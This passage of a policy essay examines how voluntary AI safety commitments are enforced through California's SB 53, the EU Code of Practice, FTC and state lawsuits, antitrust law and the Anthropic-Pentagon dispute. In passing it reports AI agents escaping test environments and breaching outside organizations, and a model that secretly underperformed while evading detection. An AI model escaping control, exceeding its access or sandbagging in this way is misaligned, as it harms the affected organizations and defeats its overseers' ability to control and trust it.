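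The fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply when a developer fails to "comply with its own AI framework", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

Whether a company is in violation therefore depends on the wording of its own framework. Suppose a framework promises outside testers at least two weeks with every frontier model before release. If the company releases a model after nine days of testing, the attorney general can prove a breach with only the dates testing began and the model was released. If the framework instead says the company "may seek outside testing where appropriate", the company could skip testing and still comply.

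In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself for models at that level, and that OpenAI lacked them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied.

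It is uncertain how a court would resolve an ambiguity like this. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt a developer. But they tend to interpret unclear penalties in favor of the accused, and a fine under SB 53 is a penalty.

The law gives companies some reason to be vague, since a precise promise creates a risk of fines that a vague one doesn't. It also limits how vague they can be, because a framework has to cover certain subjects, including thresholds and safeguards, and a company can be liable for materially false statements about its compliance. But the duty is largely to describe an approach, and a developer could truthfully describe one that involves very little outside testing.

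A company can also weaken its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why within 30 days. In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which the law did not require it to keep.

Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not count as a loss-of-control incident under SB 53, since that category requires death or injury. It could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around safety controls.

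The fine is also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A court ruling that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably harm it more than the fine would.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York will become the second state able to enforce similar duties when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

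Federal action could remove this route. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" to block state rules while doing nothing federally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. A comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support had not passed by mid-November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it with something similar, there would again be no specific penalty for breaking a safety framework.

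### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps.

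Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including AI developers, academics, civil society groups and organizations representing authors and artists. They commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 but didn't vote on the text. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

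This was much more open than the White House negotiations, but developers of general-purpose models attended extra workshops with the chairs. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected to this. Still, the published drafts let outsiders see what changed. For example, critics noticed that the third draft had moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to a list of optional ones.

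The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these requires signatories to send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and to report on each model before releasing it in Europe. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. A signatory that skips the outside evaluation has to show that one of these exceptions applies, whereas under the Seoul commitments it could decide for itself that testing wasn't appropriate.

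Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said that other parts of the code, particularly those on copyright, would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Mistral signed without ever having published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. European officials may now have a document that the public hasn't seen.

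A signatory that doesn't follow the code can no longer use it as evidence of complying with the Act, though breaking the code isn't an offense in itself. Meta, which didn't sign the code, has to convince the European Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2, 2026, and had said that for the first year it would treat signatories still implementing the code as acting in good faith. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

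The power to evaluate models may matter more than the fines. Unlike the safety institutes, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access. The Act's main weakness is that these duties apply only when a company places a model on the EU market. If a developer uses a model only inside its own offices in California, the Commission has much less power over it.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

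Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove the company intended to mislead anyone.

The FTC has long applied this test to privacy policies, many of which companies had no federal duty to write. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information that the company had told users they could keep private. Facebook settled by agreeing to an FTC order, then paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, so it could seek the penalty only because Facebook was already under an order.

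A safety promise could become enforceable in the same way, but much would depend on its wording. If a company claims that outside experts tested its new model and none did, it has made a false statement of fact. If it says that experts *will* test its next model and then changes its mind, the FTC would probably need evidence that the company never intended to have the model tested or had no reasonable basis for promising it. A statement like "we take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be deceptive.

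It may also be hard to show that the promise affected anyone's choices. A bank might choose a model partly because of how its developer tests for security flaws, but a student using a free chatbot has probably never heard of the Seoul commitments.

### The FTC's inquiry

On September 30, 2026, the day after the Accord was signed, a senior FTC official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, covering possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for information, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported.

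The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, relaying an Axios source, reports that the FTC also asked for marketing materials and plans to question the companies' top executives. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, because investigators could compare what the companies told customers with their incident records.

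The FTC hasn't said which statements it is examining, and it might be pursuing a case about unfair practices that doesn't depend on any promise. It had announced no violations as of October 1, when *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) described the investigation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps run the Super Intelligence Force, so the same official is investigating two companies that the administration is relying on to make its Accord work.

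### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His main claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but it doesn't have to identify a customer who was deceived.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment.

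These allegations make a stronger deception case than a broken promise would, because they concern what OpenAI claimed it was already doing. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

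OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

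Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In a case over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted individual communications, such as brochures, as violations, and Johnson & Johnson's final penalty was $302 million.

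The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because plaintiffs can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice is "unlawful". But the choice suggests that the older laws, which don't depend on how OpenAI worded its safety framework, were at least as useful to the state, even in a dispute about frontier AI.

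The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise either. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangered the public and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. If the state wins only on this claim, the result will provide little evidence about whether courts will enforce voluntary commitments.

On November 12, four advocacy groups filed a separate lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from continuing development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". If citing such warnings against the companies works, they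 may become less willing to discuss dangers publicly, which would make voluntary reporting less useful.

The groups must also show that they lost money or property, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. They may be able to do so, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice it is suing over.

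### Promises to investors

Securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them. In most fraud cases, they have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. But if the registration statement a company files before its initial public offering contains an important false statement or omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving intent. A federal law that protects some forecasts from lawsuits doesn't apply to these offerings.

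This became relevant to AI safety in autumn 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. Of the filing's 335 pages, 93 are about risks. Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Such warnings partly protect the company, because an investor can hardly claim to have been misled about a danger the filing described.

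A warning can be misleading if the danger it describes has already materialized. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as a possibility when the company allegedly knew it had happened. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the filing warns that Anthropic's models could gain access to other organizations' systems. The models had already breached three organizations by then, but Anthropic had announced those breaches in July, so investors would struggle to argue that it had hidden them.

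In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If Anthropic told investors it would admit evaluators while privately planning not to, shareholders could sue over a promise that was merely voluntary in September. But they would be suing over their financial losses, so a safety failure that injured the public but left the share price unchanged would give them little to claim.

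### Compulsory audits

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after objections from the technology industry. Wiener said in February 2026 that audit rules could return under California's next governor.

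Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have outside audits. Under SB 315, unlike under the Accord, a company that never hires an auditor breaks the law, even if nobody can show its models are unsafe.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors for misconduct. These measures address the risk of lenient auditors, which mandatory audits alone don't remove.

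Companies might not comply even when audits are compulsory. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Several months later, researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially influence a hiring decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does.

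A law on frontier AI could avoid much of this problem. There are only a few large developers, and their revenue and use of computing power are harder to dispute than how much a tool influenced an employer's decisions. Legislators would still have to decide what the auditor examines, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could pass a company whose framework is weak.

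### The limits of agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals can usually agree on a common safety test, because each remains free to improve its products and release them when it likes. A court would weigh the test's benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement not to release new models for six months is much riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

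An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 an engineers' association that had barred its members from competing on price argued before the US Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defense because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would face a similar difficulty if they argued that they had agreed to slow down because racing each other was too dangerous.

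European law creates similar risks. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. The case shows that an agreement about the pace of technical development can be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices. A court or regulator might treat an AI pause differently, because a pause would be meant to prevent harm, whereas the carmakers' agreement held back a technology that would have reduced it.

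White House support alone wouldn't make a pause legal. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The ruling matters for the Accord because its signatories promised to meet and agree on standards.

Each company can still legally pause on its own, as OpenAI did in August 2026, and companies can jointly ask Congress to require everyone to pause. Congress could also write an antitrust exemption for safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already provides an antitrust defense for certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements, and federal officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the Act's main purpose is to strengthen national defense and expand supply, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to slow down. The attorney general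 would also have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose.

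## Do the companies steer the government, or does the government steer the companies?

Companies and governments steer each other, and private bargaining makes this easier for both. Officials who negotiate with a handful of companies rely on them for information and access to models, and may come to serve the companies' interests. But the government is a large customer, and it can threaten a company that refuses its demands. In the best-documented case, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

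### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Suppose a rule earns five companies $100 million each and costs 250 million people $2 each. The companies will hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone else will write a letter to save $2. Stigler found signs of such influence in American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucking was less of a competitive threat to railroads.

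A theory this broad can make any rule a company likes look like capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest requires, in terms others can dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended the change and did enough to plausibly cause it. The test doesn't require a bribe, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out that capture need not be corrupt.

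Capture can produce too little regulation as well as rules that favor established firms. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and the experts worried mostly about weak or missing rules. Fifteen said companies gain influence by setting the agenda. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people suspect, but they don't meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

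### How companies might steer officials

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Officials may also come to see a problem the way industry experts do, without anyone asking them for a favor. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) calls this the cultural side of capture.

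Governments' dependence on the companies is well documented. Developers decide what testers see, and the Seoul commitments took their main idea from policies that companies had already written. But nobody has shown that officials with better information would have demanded something else. Independent testing can reduce the dependence, as when UK AISI found misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra that one of OpenAI's main tests had missed.

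Safety institutes depend on developers for access to models, so an institute that angers a developer could lose access to its next one. In April 2024, months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers still hadn't let UK AISI test their models before release. But there is no public case of a company cutting off an institute to punish it for a bad result, or of an institute softening a report to avoid being cut off. UK AISI published unflattering findings about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and still got later models to test. Self-censorship would leave little trace, though, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

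Staff move in both directions between governments and AI companies. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became UK AISI's chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025, and Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. An official who hopes for such a job might go easy on a future employer, but a government that refused to hire from AI companies would have few people able to test a frontier model. It has not been shown that any of these moves changed an official decision.

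The clearest case of a government acting on this suspicion also involved its dispute with Anthropic. Collin Burns, who was removed as director of the American center in April 2026 after four days, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Giving up the shares had eliminated a real conflict of interest, so his removal may have had more to do with the dispute than with any risk of capture.

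Lobbying is the channel of influence with the best evidence because it leaves documents. In June 2023 Time magazine published papers showing that OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Parliament's later draft of the AI Act dropped wording that would have treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. The papers show that OpenAI wanted this change and lobbied for it, but other companies wanted it too, so they don't prove that OpenAI's lobbying caused it. OpenAI also did not escape regulation, since the final Act put separate duties on the most capable models.

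The executive order of June 2026 is a clearer test, because companies pushed for a shorter government testing period and the signed order cut the maximum from 90 days to 30. But there is no agreed view of how long a proper test takes. The change looks like capture if testers need 60 days, but if 20 are enough, the companies may simply have corrected a bad draft.

### Are institutes without power safer from capture?

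Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, take seriously the concern that close voluntary relations with companies could lead to capture, weakening oversight and reducing the appetite for effective regulation. They reply that the strongest state powers, such as regulation, can stay with other agencies while an institute sticks to research, standards and cooperation. A company would then gain little by influencing the institute, which couldn't fine it or block its product.

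This reasoning made sense in 2024, when a bad result led to a conversation with the developer. It is weaker once others act on the results. If a department bought only models that the American center had rated safe against hacking, a company seeking a $200 million contract would have as much reason to influence the center as to influence a regulator, even though the center still can't fine anyone. Companies could have a similar incentive when they release models, because government tests now help determine which models go through the White House's early-access process. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, as Tom's Hardware reported.

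The reply also addresses only a company's motive to influence an institute, not how easily it could do so. A lack of power makes an institute easier to influence because, unlike a regulator, it has to ask for a model and can't demand one. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that putting technical expertise and regulatory power in one agency could have benefits. An institute whose results matter probably needs either a legal right to test or a rule requiring it to publish what it finds.

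### Pressure without a rule

A government can also make a company change its behavior without passing a law or issuing a regulation. It can attach conditions to contracts, threaten to use an unrelated power, or label the company a security risk, which scares off other customers.

An agency that dislikes a product's terms can buy another product without coercing the seller, who is then no worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. The seller is much worse off if the agency also orders the seller's other customers to leave. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, relied on this distinction in court, arguing that the government could decline to buy Claude without also imposing a damaging label.

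### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

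In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the government and that no vendor should have a veto over them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon was thereby using its position as a large customer to set terms for the whole industry without legislation.

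On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

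The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth announced the designation and prohibited military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the same time. The formal justification, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, is dated March 2, after both announcements. Two days later Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the contract they were still negotiating, and wrote "I think we are very close here".

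The measures immediately hurt Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
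|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Statute the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Other measures challenged | Trump's government-wide ban; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
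| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. The memo said that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the law did not allow the ban to cover contractors' unrelated business, but she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

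In Washington, the majority held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude, so the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse authorized work. They said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. Their decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude.

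Much of the dispute depends on whether the Pentagon could detect a hidden restriction. Lin noted that Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government replied that Anthropic could build in a restriction beforehand. In OpenAI's experiments, Astra usually escaped detection when told to underperform in secret, which gives that worry some support. But the same risk applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others. The government's remaining objection was that it didn't trust Anthropic, and its evidence was mostly the company's public criticism.

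The Washington ruling matters for voluntary commitments because every safety framework involves limits on what a model will do. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If the majority's reading stands, a developer that openly builds in a limit can be labeled a supply chain risk, just as a saboteur can, so a company that wants military contracts has a reason not to adopt such limits.

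Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

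### The line between persuasion and coercion

Under the US Constitution, officials may argue with a company, criticize it and ask it for things, but they may not use threats to suppress speech, even threats they have no formal power to carry out.

The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that informal government pressure can be unconstitutional censorship. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it recommended obscenity prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the books. The commission couldn't ban a book or prosecute anyone, and distributors were legally free to ignore it, but the Court judged the commission by what it did in practice.

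*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the rule to financial pressure. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. The protection is limited in practice. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

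Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the government's claim that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. The government also argued that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in silence. She found that it hadn't proved this, though the argument might succeed with better evidence. These precedents protect speech, so they offer much less to a company that officials punish for quietly declining a safety test or keeping a model on the market. That company would have to rely on other law, such as its right to a hearing before the government labels it a risk. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to such a hearing too.

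The reported White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic delay sharing models with UK AISI shows how hard it can be to tell a request from a threat. No penalty has been reported, so on its face it was only a request. But it came about six months after the blacklisting, and either company could have seen it as an implied threat.

### Telling a free agreement from a captured or coerced one

The best evidence of coercion is what happens to a company that refuses to sign. In a free negotiation, it loses only the deal. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 Accord, and neither appears to have suffered for it, which suggests that they were free to refuse. Anthropic was in a harder position. It signed four days after losing in the Washington court, and Michael, who had called the company hostile in his memo, soon became one of the officials running the Super Intelligence Force. But Amodei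 had already asked for stricter measures than the Accord contains, so the government hardly needed to force him to sign.

To detect capture, outsiders would need to compare the final text with what officials first asked for and what each company proposed. Treating the industry as a single interest can mislead, because the Accord suits Meta and Nvidia better than it suits Anthropic. If Meta or Nvidia weakened a stricter official draft, that would be evidence of capture. If officials never wanted stricter terms, the companies accepted what the government preferred.

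An agreement can also be both coerced and captured, because a company that signs under threat has a strong incentive to push for vague wording. Publishing the Accord's drafts, as the EU did for its code, would help outsiders check for both, as would publishing a record of what officials said would happen to companies that refused to sign.

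## Is it legitimate to govern AI through negotiated promises?

Negotiated promises are a defensible stopgap but a poor permanent way to govern AI. An elected government can ask companies for safety measures, and companies can promise them, without anyone else's permission. But the promises help determine how much danger other people have to live with, and those people can rarely find out how a company decided, question the decision or get it changed. The best excuse for this is that the alternative was often no check at all, but that excuse gets weaker as laws become feasible.

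### The right to rule and public acceptance

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. The paper defines ruling as making rules and using penalties or benefits to get others to follow them.

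It is unclear whether a voluntary promise governs anyone. The companies agreed to it, and Buchanan and Keohane accept that agreement can bind. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules has a reason to follow them, even if a particular rule seems useless. By the same reasoning, Google and xAI ought to hire the auditor that the 2026 Accord calls for, but Microsoft, which never signed, has no such duty.

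The difficulty is that these promises affect people who never agreed to them. When a company decides how dangerous a model must be before withholding it, it affects the chance that a hospital will suffer a cyberattack. Neighbors of a chemical plant are in much the same position, and few people think the plant's owner alone should decide how much the plant can emit.

Buchanan and Keohane don't require a legitimate institution to be fully just. People disagree too much about justice to make it the standard, and progress toward justice needs working institutions. Critics should try to improve the Accord if it is legitimate but flawed, but they have no reason to support it if it is illegitimate, even while they wait for something better.

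Opinion polls can measure only public acceptance. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey came before the Accord, so it doesn't show what people think of that agreement, but it suggests that neither party to the negotiations started with much public trust. Greater trust would make the promises more stable, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to make them on the public's behalf.

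### Who has to explain what to whom

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist.

Voluntary arrangements can meet this definition. Bovens allows an obligation to be self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, and consequences to be informal, such as damage to a reputation. But he doesn't count transparency as accountability, because publishing a document doesn't mean any particular body will examine it. He also excludes consultation before a decision, since accountability means answering for something already done.

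The table applies his questions to five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who must explain | To whom | With what information | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 Accord | The company's control and checking teams, and its outside auditor | A committee of the company's own board | Findings on the company's controls, with no duty to publish them | The committee has the problems fixed; no outside penalty |
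| Seoul commitments | The company | The public, with more detail for "trusted actors" such as the home government | A safety framework and an account of how the company carries it out | Criticism |
| US testing agreements | The developer | The US testing center in the Commerce Department | Access to the model, often with fewer safeguards | Voluntary changes to the product; strained relations if the company refuses |
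| Company frameworks | Staff and executives | Senior executives or the board, depending on the company | Internal test results; the public sees the framework | Delay or reversal of a release; in California, fines for large developers that break their own framework |
| EU Code of Practice | The signatory | The EU's AI Office | A framework, a report on each model and usually an independent evaluation | Loss of the code as evidence of compliance; fines or restrictions if the company breaks the AI Act |

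The EU Code comes closest to Bovens's definition of accountability, because a public body can demand an explanation and the law behind the code provides penalties. The Seoul commitments produce information but don't name a body that must question the companies. A journalist or parliamentary committee can question them, but a company can decline to answer.

The Accord does create a forum, since executives will have to answer to a board committee about safety. That is an improvement at a company where they previously answered to nobody. But directors usually owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Someone harmed by a model can't question the committee, and the committee doesn't have to tell them what it found.

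The US testing agreements are weak in a different way, because the center can form an independent judgment but has no power to act on it. Bovens notes that many ombudsmen and audit offices can't enforce their findings either. They get their influence by reporting to a minister or a parliament, which he calls "diagonal accountability". UK AISI partly fits this description, since it publishes results and its director answers questions from Parliament. The American center fits it less well now that it has stopped publishing some of its reports. Even if the center kept its superiors well informed, they could do little, because no federal statute requires a developer to act on a bad result.

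It can also be hard to know who should answer for a decision. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands". For example, a committee may propose a policy, several managers may change it, and some of them may have left by the time it fails. OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra didn't name the people who approved its release. A forum can hold the whole organization responsible, blame the person at the top, or judge each person by their own contribution. The last option is the fairest, but it requires records of who decided what, and none of the five arrangements guarantees that the public or an outside body will see those records.

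Officials who negotiate promises should have to explain themselves too. Voters and legislators can't easily judge a deal whose text they haven't seen, such as the White House's unpublished testing framework.

Bovens suggests judging an accountability arrangement by whether it gives elected bodies control, prevents abuses of power, and helps organizations learn. He had public authorities in mind, but his criteria also suit AI companies. The Accord does best on learning, because an honest audit can show a company where its controls fail. It does worst on democratic control, because it doesn't send the findings to any elected body. It might prevent some abuses of power, since a board committee could restrain a reckless chief executive, but it does nothing to stop officials from using private meetings to put improper pressure on a company.

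### Participation, procedure and results

Accountability is one source of legitimacy. In his 1999 work on the European Union, Fritz Scharpf described two others. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in decisions, directly or through representatives. Output legitimacy comes from how well the decisions solve people's problems.

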